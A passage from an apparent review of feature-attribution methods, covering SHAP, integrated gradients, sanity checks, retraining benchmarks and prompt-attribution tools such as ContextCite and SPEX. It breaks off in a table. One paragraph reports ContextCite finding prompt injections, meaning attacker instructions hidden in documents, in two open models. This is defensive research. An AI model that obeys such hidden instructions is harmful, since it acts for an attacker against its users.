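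Computing the scores is hard for the same reason. According to *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025), measuring an interaction among k features requires an alternating sum over all 2^k ways of including or leaving them out, and an interaction score combines such sums over different sets of the other features. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes existing estimators as either slow or inaccurate. SHAP-IQ is fast but has high variance, while KernelSHAP-IQ is accurate but needs an impractical number of model runs to fit so many terms.

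Researchers who use interactions only to improve their estimates of ordinary SHAP values run into the same limit. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, but with 60 or more features it can include only a few of the three-way terms, of which there are at least 34,220. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) first fits a decision-tree model to find which interactions are worth including. This saves a lot of computation, but the result depends on whether the tree model finds the right interactions.

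Bordt and von Luxburg tested how much data the estimates need. They used a checkerboard function in several dimensions, which consists of a single interaction among all the features it uses. They estimated the value function using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates also showed smaller interactions that did not exist.

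### Whether trained models are simple enough

Bordt and von Luxburg measured interaction in trained models as the average number of features in a part, with larger parts counting more, so a model without interactions scores 1. They compared a GAM, boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier on four small datasets, but did not include neural networks. The GAMs were fairly accurate, although on the more complex datasets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. So a model can contain far more interaction than the task requires, and a user can't infer from a simple task that the model is simple.

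*InstaSHAP* proposes a practical check, which is to train a GAM on the same data. If it easily matches the accuracy or the predictions of the original model, users can generally trust SHAP values on that dataset. Its experiments, which use neural networks, gave mixed results:

| Task | Neural network | GAM without interactions | GAM with some interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly bicycle rentals (error, lower is better) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
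| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in a photograph (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

Time of day affects bicycle rentals differently on workdays and weekends, and no sum of separate curves can represent that. For tree species, the main features are altitude and soil type, which are correlated. In both cases, adding a few interactions was enough to do slightly better than the network. For the birds, the simplest GAM added up contributions from separate patches of the photograph, and even with blocks of 3 × 3 patches, a gap of 18 percentage points remained.

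The paper takes the gap for birds as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies this network. That is plausible, but the gap could be partly due to how the GAM was built, and the paper concedes that another design might do better. I think equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features. The GAM should therefore match the network's predictions as well as its accuracy. Even then, it matches them only on real data, whereas interventional SHAP values also depend on recombined inputs that may never occur. If the GAM does match the network's predictions, there is a good case for using it instead of the network, because its curves can be read directly.

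A GAM that passes may still have badly behaved individual curves. Ruling this out requires a further guarantee, such as a limit β on how fast the slope changes or a limit on the number of jumps. Many neural networks have no finite β. For example, the slope of a ReLU network changes abruptly at creases unless the network is linear.

Günther and colleagues cite some encouraging findings from image classification. The gradients of ordinary networks often look like noise, while those of networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs are frequently easier for people to interpret. Other researchers have reported that networks built with a strict limit on their steepness are easier to explain. But Günther and colleagues' theorem implies that a limit on steepness alone is not enough to make gradients informative, and they leave the connection to future work.

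Other guarantees are easier to get. Anyone with access to a decision tree can look up its depth. In some lenders' models, a higher income can never lower the score, and a user who knows this doesn't need an attribution to tell which way income moves the score. But a rejected applicant normally receives only a decision and perhaps a list of reasons, so the lender would also have to disclose the constraint.

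## Testing attributions on models whose behaviour is known

The impossibility theorem shows that attributions mislead on some models in a rich class, but they might not mislead on the networks that people train in practice. To find out, researchers have to learn what a model does without using attributions, and then compare the attributions with what they learned.

An attribution map can look right and still be wrong, because a network may use different features than people do (*AttributionLab*, 2023). Early studies of image networks judged methods by how well their maps matched what people find important in a picture. Under that test, a method would wrongly get credit for highlighting the dog in a photograph when the network relies on the grass behind it.

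A better approach is to run the model on altered inputs and measure how its output changes. Another is to train a model on data where it has to rely on a planted feature.

### Small changes to trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues altered the inputs to networks trained on five standard tables of data (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalones) and three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset they trained ten networks that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers reached average test accuracies between 80% and 100%. They then picked 20 test inputs per dataset and computed attributions for every non-categorical feature or, for images, a sample of ten pixels.

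To measure the true behaviour, they made 20 copies of each input and changed one feature across them in even steps, from 10% of its range below its actual value to 10% above. For recourse, they compared the average output on the upper half of the copies with the average on the lower half. For spurious features, they calculated the variance of the output over the copies and counted the output as sensitive to the feature if this variance exceeded the 80th percentile of the variances for 100 other inputs.

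A threshold rule turned each attribution into an answer. For recourse, an attribution above the threshold meant a recommendation to raise the feature. For spurious features, an absolute attribution above the threshold meant that the output counted as sensitive. Each of 40 thresholds gives one pair of specificity and sensitivity values, and the pairs trace a curve, which for random guessing is a straight diagonal.

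SHAP and integrated gradients stayed close to that diagonal in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on small tables can be quite simple, so that the slope at the input describes them well. On images, every method was close to guessing. Ranges between 1% and 50% gave similar results.

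Bilodeau and colleagues note that accuracy would be a misleading measure here. Only about a fifth of the cases should count as sensitive under their definition, so always answering "not sensitive" would be right about 80% of the time.

### How much the design explains

The recourse result is weaker than it looks, because the rule ignores where the input lies relative to the baseline. For two applicants whose incomes are two units above and two units below average, the linear model 3 × income gives attributions of 6 and −6, and the model −3 × income gives −6 and 6. With a threshold of zero, the rule gets the direction right for one applicant and wrong for the other under each model, which puts it exactly on the diagonal. Dividing each attribution by the applicant's difference from the average income, as before, gives the right direction every time. SHAP could therefore appear no better than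 guessing in this experiment even on models that it describes perfectly.

The same point may explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which was each feature's average in the rescaled data, than with a baseline of every feature at its minimum. No feature can lie below its minimum, so with the minimum as baseline, each attribution in a linear model has the same sign as the weight. But the curves were often near the diagonal with that baseline too, so the sign problem can't be the whole explanation.

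The rule does match common practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work that uses the sign and size of attributions to decide which features to adjust for fairness. The experiment is good evidence against that practice, but it can't show that every other rule would fail too, which the theorem does show for its worst case. The spurious-feature test is less vulnerable to the objection because it ignores signs, and a larger weight tends to produce a larger attribution, whether positive or negative.

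Sampling error probably matters little for the tables. The SHAP estimates used 100 background rows and 500 subsets, and a table with ten features has only 1,024 subsets. For images, the estimates used an option in the SHAP library that hides blocks of pixels together, so the values for single pixels are rough.

Testing single pixels is a bigger limitation, because few people want to know what happens when one pixel gets 10% brighter, and a watermark covers many pixels. The gradient's failure on images is also surprising, since it must be right for small enough changes to a smooth model. At ranges below 1%, the computed output sometimes didn't change at all, so rounding may have distorted the measurements at somewhat larger ranges too. The networks may also be too nonlinear over those ranges for the gradient to be accurate.

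Finally, both questions concern small changes around the input. SHAP and integrated gradients might have done better at predicting what happens when a feature returns to its baseline value, which the experiment doesn't test.

### Randomising the network

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers tested attributions in several other ways, mostly on image networks. One of the best-known tests is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map is an image that shows each pixel's attribution. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so an attribution that describes the network should change.

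The gradient changed, as it should, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar if they ignored the signs of the attributions, but with signs included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers.

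Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network. Suppose a model adds up all the pixels with weights of either 1 or −1, and the baseline is black. Each attribution is then the pixel's brightness or its negative. A map of the absolute values is therefore a copy of the photograph whatever the weights are, and only the signs depend on the model.

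In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. The integrated-gradients maps for handwritten digits changed, especially in their signs, but the digit remained clearly visible. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken such a map for a legitimate explanation.

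Passing the test is only weak evidence for a method, since one that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass. The result can also depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, so this test gives no reason to prefer either method.

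### Removing pixels and retraining

Another common test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and records how far the network's accuracy falls. The earlier objection applies here, because the altered pictures are unlike any in the network's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this problem is. When they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

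They therefore retrained the network after every removal, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in all training and test images with the average colour, trained five new networks and averaged their accuracy. A good ranking places the most useful pixels first, so removing them should leave the new networks with little to learn from. The table gives accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed, so lower numbers indicate a better ranking.

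| Ranking of the pixels | Food 101 | Birdsnap | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 68.37% | 38.12% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector that ignores the model | 69.58% | 44.33% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 78.36% | 56.08% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87% | 60.30% | 68.20% |
| Integrated gradients, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 27.81% | 14.93% | 29.41% |

Integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets. On Food 101, the retrained networks' accuracy fell by less than four percentage points from the original 84.54%, even with 90% of each picture removed.

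Much of this may come from the way the test treats negative attributions. It ranks pixels from the most positive value to the most negative, so the last 10% have the most negative values. These pixels may be highly informative, for example because they count as evidence against a class. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions first, so that only their size mattered, the basic methods did slightly better than the random ranking. Averaging the squared attributions over noisy copies of each image improved the results far more, and they could not fully explain why.

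The test result also depends on what a different network can learn. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only the first of two equally good features. With that feature removed, a retrained model can use the second and be just as accurate, so a correct attribution would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant and remove pixels in several stages, hoping to see accuracy drop sharply once the last copy of some information is gone.

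Hooker and colleagues did not test SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the same procedure on small photographs and included DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks. With DeepSHAP or integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Other methods did much better, and the best ones produced smooth maps. Smoothing the map from one of the researchers' own methods raised its score to about the level of the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version presented at a 2026 workshop, likewise reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. A poor score may therefore partly reflect how scattered the pixels highlighted by a method are.

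### Planting a feature

Zhou and colleagues wanted to be sure which feature a model was using. They collected photographs of similar bird species and assigned the labels by coin flip, so nothing in the original pictures could predict them. Then they altered every picture with a positive label by adding a watermark, blur or pixel noise, or by changing the brightness or hue of part of the picture. A network that labels nearly all of these pictures correctly must be using the alteration.

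Of 100 networks, 70 reached a test accuracy above 95%. The attributions for these should fall almost entirely within the region that the alteration can affect. The researchers measured the share of the total absolute attribution that did so. SHAP was the best of the five methods, with 69% on average in regions that covered 40% of the picture. (The others were the gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Integrated gradients were not in the comparison.)

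Random attributions would have put 40% in that region, so SHAP clearly responded to the planted feature. On average, a pixel inside the region received about three times as much attribution as one outside. Small errors on thousands of other pixels add up in this measure, so a map can look better than its score suggests. Still, nearly a third of the attribution fell on pixels that contributed almost nothing to the network's success.

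The averages hide large differences between kinds of alteration. SHAP worked best for watermarks. The watermark's share of the attribution rose steadily as a network learned to use it, and fell when the researchers made the bird more informative. These trends were weak or absent for the other alterations. SHAP was also better at detecting larger watermarks, although people are most likely to need help with subtle artefacts. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, even when the absence caused a negative prediction.

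*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) had compared attributions between pairs of models for which the relative importance of a feature was supposed to be known. Some methods produced more false positives than others. Zhou and colleagues argue that an object correlated with the label may not matter to a network that can predict the label from the background alone. Their use of coin flips avoids this problem.

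### False alarms and unknown signals

A developer who checks for spurious features also needs to know how often a method raises a false alarm. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every picture of one class. They called a network spurious if adding the signal to other pictures switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

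They then compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. Their similarity score is 1 for identical pictures and far below 0.1 for two random ones. The scores for integrated gradients on pictures with the tag were:

| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bone age | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
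| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the map highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it, so the method works less well than the first column alone would suggest. The plain gradient did no better there, scoring 0.71 and 0.76. A rule for detecting reliance on the tag could therefore have high sensitivity on these pictures but very low specificity. The ideal map is a demanding standard for the first column, because a network that relies on the tag may use the bones as well.

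All the methods had trouble with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there. Adebayo and colleagues also considered a developer who doesn't know about the tag and only looks at pictures without one. They compared the maps from spurious and normal networks on those pictures and concluded that the maps wouldn't reveal the problem. Their results are inconclusive. The similarity for integrated gradients was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ, but two normal networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation and concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may reveal unknown signals.

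A study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, tested whether people notice when a network relies on a spurious signal. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network that classified dog breeds. Among those who had not been warned about spurious signals, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The median for a normal network was 4 with or without the maps. The maps therefore made people more cautious about the spurious network, but a typical participant still didn't reject it. The study did not test SHAP or integrated gradients.

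As Zhou and colleagues note, a developer who already suspects a particular tag can more simply compare the model's predictions on pictures with and without it. Attributions would be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, but the evidence for them is weakest in that case.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks use more controlled models but have not shown any one attribution method to be best. *XAI-Units* (2025), named after unit tests in software, pairs datasets with models whose formulas are known, so the correct attributions can be calculated. It defines these attributions relative to a baseline, on the grounds that this captures a feature's full effect and not just the effect of small local changes.

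That definition favours some methods. For the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the correct attribution at x = 2 with baseline 0 would be 1, which integrated gradients return. The gradient returns 0, which is wrong under that definition but right under Bilodeau and colleagues' local definition, because small changes at x = 2 have no effect. Benchmarks based on the two definitions could therefore rank the same methods in opposite orders, even if neither benchmark contains a mistake.

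*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares methods on synthetic tabular data and on real income and credit data. No method was best under all conditions. The paper warns against choosing a method by reputation and recommends that automated systems show users which method they use and how accurate it has proved.

Different methods still rank features very differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This doesn't show which method is wrong, but two colleagues who each choose a different method by habit may get quite different lists of important features.

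### Attributions that exposed real flaws

The strongest evidence in favour of integrated gradients comes from chemistry. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined whether accurate networks make their predictions for the right reasons. They invented 16 rules for when a molecule binds to a protein, based on which fragments (small groups of atoms that occur in many molecules) it contains. One rule was "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl". They used the rules to label real molecules, including equal numbers with each combination of the relevant fragments for each rule, and then trained two kinds of network.

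The baseline was an input with all features set to zero. The networks were trained to return 0.5 for it, so that the attributions would start from a neutral prediction.

They scored both the predictions and the attributions by AUC, the area under the curve that sensitivity traces as the threshold changes. For attributions, this is the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the rule's fragments ranks above a randomly chosen other atom in the molecule. (If the rule requires a fragment to be absent, its atoms should rank lowest instead.) A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Four of the rules show the pattern:

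| Rule | Graph convolution: predictions | Graph convolution: attributions | Message passing: predictions | Message passing: attributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The predictions on new molecules were almost perfect throughout, but the attributions got worse as the rules became more complicated. Either the attributions were wrong, or the networks had learned something other than the rule.

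McCloskey and colleagues looked for atoms that received unexpected attributions in several molecules and made small changes there. One molecule contained a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl, and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. The researchers altered some wrongly highlighted atoms in its rings and moved the amine one carbon further away from them. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but its predicted probability was 0.20. For another rule, changing one highlighted carbonyl lowered the prediction from 0.97 to 0.018, although the rule didn't involve carbonyls. The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution score was not high.

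They then applied the method to a real dataset for the protein ADRB2, with labels based on a plausible rule for binding. The rule required a benzene ring attached by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine group. The network's predictions had an AUC of 1.0, but its attributions scored only 0.11 and consistently highlighted only the amine group. This suggested that the network was ignoring the rest of the rule. The network still gave a binding probability of 0.995 to a slightly altered molecule that no longer satisfied the rule.

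These are discoveries about the networks that held-out accuracy had not revealed. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) found the same combination of accurate predictions and poor attributions in other chemistry models, including logistic regressions and random forests. The researchers also used the misplaced attributions to construct molecules that the models got wrong.

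Pramod Mudrakarta, Ankur Taly and colleagues had used integrated gradients in a similar way in 2018, to find questions that made question-answering models fail. McCloskey and colleagues describe the general approach as looking for too much attribution on features that shouldn't matter, or too little on features that should. Suppose someone asks about the red car in a photograph that also shows a blue one, and the word "red" receives almost no attribution. A tester can change "red" to "blue" and see whether the model gives the same answer. If it does, and the two cars call for different answers, the model has failed to use an important word.

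### Why a good lead is not a proof

The successes in chemistry are compatible with the impossibility theorem. In a rich class, a network with a flaw can have the same attributions as a network without it. McCloskey and colleagues had two explanations for the poor attribution scores, and could decide between them only by looking at the network's predictions for altered molecules.

They regard the successful changes as confirmation that the attributions were faithful to the networks, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. They did not report how often a chemist would succeed by changing atoms at random or on a hunch, so some of the failures might have been easy to find without the attributions. They also did not report searching as thoroughly for failures where the attribution score was high. Their results suggest that a low score is good evidence of a flaw, but they give much less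 reason to think that a network with a high score is sound.

Unreliable attributions can still save a lot of work. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to a molecule, and ten of them would expose an error in the network. A chemist who tries 20 changes at random has less than a one-in-five chance of finding any of the ten. If attributions instead produce a list of 20 changes that includes six of the ten, most of the list is wrong, but the chemist can find the six with only 20 runs of the network.

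The same list would be poor evidence that the network has no other errors, because it misses four of the ten. One altered molecule is enough to prove that a network doesn't follow a rule, but to prove that it does, the chemist would have to rule out failures on every molecule, including those with unremarkable attributions.

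## Attributing a language model's output to parts of its prompt

A language model's prompt may contain a question and several long documents. Someone checking the model's answer may want to know which parts of the prompt led to it, so the features are words, sentences or whole documents. An attribution divides a number among these features, but the answer is text, so researchers usually use the probability that the model assigns to that exact answer after they remove part of the prompt.

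Removing part of a prompt is harder to define than removing a value from a table of loan applications. A missing income can be replaced by the average income, but there is no average sentence, and deleting a sentence can change what the sentences around it mean. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about John, followed by one about Charlie and one that begins with "he". If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John. Attribution can also take a lot of computation, because a prompt can have thousands of words and every query requires running a large model.

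But removals make the attributions testable. A sentence is either present or absent, so anyone can use the attributions to predict the model's output for new combinations of removed sentences, then run the model to check. Accurate predictions would show that the attributions capture part of the input-output function, which completeness and the other axioms don't guarantee.

### Fitting a line to random removals

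ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Delete each sentence of the documents with probability 1/2, and record the probability p of the original answer. Repeat this with new random deletions, typically 32 times.
2. Convert each p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
3. Fit a linear model to the results with Lasso, which sets most weights to zero. Each sentence's weight is its attribution.

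A small number of queries can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k out of d sentences matter, the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to k log d. One prompt about the weather in Antarctica had 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear model fitted well after 32 queries.

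The saving depends on the length of the text. Removing each sentence in turn takes one query per sentence, and the news articles in the experiments averaged only 32 sentences, while the Wikipedia articles in another dataset averaged 166. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, a 2026 paper, studies how many queries are enough to approximate the effects of all these individual removals at once, assuming the model is stable in a certain sense.

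Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite mainly on two fairly small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In the other, they removed new random sets of sentences, added up the weights of the sentences that remained, and checked whether these sums ranked the removals in the same order as the actual probabilities. With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and similarity in meaning on both tests. It also found more influential sentences than a version that weighted the removals as KernelSHAP does. The rankings were less accurate with single words as features, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

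A linear model can fail when two passages contain the same information and either is enough for the answer. This is the "or" model from earlier, and a question that needs both passages is the "and" model. ContextCite would give the two passages equal weights in either case. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few removals to check the fit, which would at least show that the weights leave something out.

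They also used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. With Llama-3-8B, the injected text got the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks. With Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones. One apparent miss, in which Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article, may have been correct. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, and the model still refused when the injection was removed. However, every prompt in these tests contained a successful attack. ContextCite ranks some sentence highest even when there is no attack, so a user still has to read that sentence to find out whether there was one.

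### Adding interactions

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where scoring words separately is misleading. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the combination of "never" and "fails" makes the review positive, but methods that don't account for interactions between words credit each word separately.

SPEX writes the output as a sum with one term for every set of features. A term changes sign each time one of its features is removed. Let s₁ be 1 if the first passage is present and −1 if it is missing, and s₂ the same for the second passage. Then

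and: 1/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 + s₁s₂/4

or: 3/4 + s₁/4 + s₂/4 − s₁s₂/4

The terms for single passages are equal, but the last term tells the two models apart.

With n features there are 2ⁿ terms, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these involve few features. It queries the model with chosen sets of features removed, which sorts the terms into groups, most of which contain at most one large term. Further removals flip that term's sign in a pattern that identifies its features. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code, a tool designed for recovering messages from noisy channels. For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, it found about 82 terms on average.

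Kang and colleagues then predicted the output for 10,000 random removals per text and measured the accuracy by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. DistilBERT, a small classifier, processed the reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B processed the questions.

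| Text | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a passage, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Questions about a passage, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| Questions about several articles, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
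| Questions about several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX recovered much of the function, and more than LIME did, but it left a third or more of the variation unexplained on the question-answering tasks. For texts of 16 to 31 sentences, a method that scores every set of up to three features did slightly better than SPEX, with 0.72, but it takes too long on longer texts. SPEX got a perfect 1.00 for reviews of 8 to 15 words. That score means little, because SPEX used more than 16,000 queries per review and a 13-word review has only 8,192 possible removals, so few of the test removals can have been new.

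### Why SHAP scores below zero

Kang and colleagues explain SHAP's poor scores by its purpose. Shapley values have to add up to the full output, but nothing requires them to predict the output for other removals. The two-passage models show what this costs even when the values are exact. To predict an output from Shapley values, take the output with everything removed and add the values of the passages that are present:

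| Model | R² of the best linear fit | R² of exact Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two passages, both needed | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Two passages, either enough | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Three passages, all needed | 0.43 | −0.90 |

In the last model, each Shapley value is 1/3, so the prediction with two passages present is 2/3, but the actual output is 0. The best linear fit gives each passage a weight of only 1/4 and also lowers the starting point, so it is wrong about the complete prompt but closer on average. (Its weights are Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all sets of the other features, with every set counting equally.)

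Exact Shapley values can therefore score below zero, but a score of −17.31 may also include a lot of sampling error. The program makes a prediction by summing about half of the more than 1,000 values, so small errors in the values add up.

The test also favours methods designed for random removals. When each of 1,000 words stays with probability 1/2, almost every test text keeps between 450 and 550 of them. Kang and colleagues replaced the removed words with a marker for an unknown word, so the scores reflect the model's behaviour on texts that are about half markers. The test almost never removes just one sentence from an otherwise complete prompt, and a user who wants to know the effect of doing so can find out with one query.

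### Using interactions to find an error

Kang and colleagues also looked at a changed version of the trolley problem, a moral puzzle. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In their version, it is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The prompt ends by mentioning that pulling it could cause physical strain. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time.

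SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among those two occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be repeating the answer to the original puzzle, which is plausible, but removing words from the prompt doesn't establish it. A better test would be to tell the same story without a trolley or a lever.

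A second model, Llama-3.2-3B, was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about physical strain, which is surprising because that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. Based on these scores, the researchers deleted the sentence, and accuracy rose to 20.8%, which confirmed that the sentence had been lowering the model's accuracy.

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that when a large set of words has a strong interaction, most of its slightly smaller subsets do too. Boosted trees are good at learning this structure, so the researchers trained them on the model's outputs after removing words at random, then extracted the interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX's predictions with about a tenth as many queries. With more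 queries, the linear fit stopped improving while the trees kept improving, which suggests that interactions account for much of what linear attributions miss.

SPEX's interactions also overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering the questions about several articles. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a set of words rather than interactions between them, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets. A model may also answer correctly from sentences people would not choose, so the overlap is weaker evidence than SPEX's predictions on new removals.

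### Removing a passage and rewording it

Perfectly predicting a model's output after every possible removal from its prompt would not reveal how it responds when a passage is reworded. Suppose a document states that a firm "was founded in 1990", and the user asks when the firm began. One model understands the sentence, and another copies any year that follows the word "founded". Both answer correctly when the sentence is present and fail when it is missing, so they have the same output for every removal and the same attributions. If the document instead states that the firm "opened its doors in 1990", only the first model still answers correctly. Removals also don't reveal the effect of moving a passage, replacing a fact in it or adding a new document.

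Removing a passage can also have little effect even when it contains the answer, because the model may know the fact from its training. In one of the ContextCite examples, Llama-3-8B correctly named the party of an Australian politician, but the highest score of any sentence in the article was 0.04, compared with 34.3 for a sentence in a news summary. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) similarly reports that on biographies, removing the chosen sentences had a limited effect for every method tested, because models can produce plausible text from memory. A passage with a low score may therefore still support the answer, and one with a high score may not, since the model may have misread it.

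Using the probability of the original wording can also hide a source. Suppose an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, and ContextCite keeps the first in place while it scores the second. It may therefore find no source for the age, although the birth year came from the document. A fall in probability can also mean only that the model would now phrase the same answer differently.

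Researchers can test how part of a prompt affects a model's output by removing that part and letting the model write a new answer, but the answer also varies by chance. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) accounts for this in a study of a model that forecasts events from news articles. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time and averaged the forecast over three answers. They also reran the unchanged prompts to measure how much the forecasts vary when nothing is removed.

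*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the earlier objection about deleting pixels to all methods that remove features. The objection is that the model's training has to cover the changes to the input that define an attribution. This objection is strong when markers have replaced half the words in a text, but weaker when a sentence or document has been deleted, since ordinary texts leave out sentences all the time.

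An open model's attributions are a weak guide to which sentences another model uses, and a very poor guide to which words. This matters because many companies don't give outsiders the probabilities that these methods need, so outsiders might explain an open model instead and apply the result to a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measured how well removal-based attributions agree between models. The median agreement for sentences was 0.45 across all pairs of models, and 0.40 when an open model stood in for a closed one. For single words it was 0.17.

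### Asking the model to explain itself

An alternative that takes much less computation is to ask the language model which parts of the prompt mattered. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared such self-explanations with established methods on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as two listings for the same camera. They used ten datasets and three models: ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B.

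To test an attribution, they removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-ranked, and plotted the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on the matching pairs. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. They also tested counterfactual explanations by making the suggested changes and checking whether the model's answer flipped.

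| Test | Self-explanations | Established methods and a hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the curve, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | Below 0.1 |
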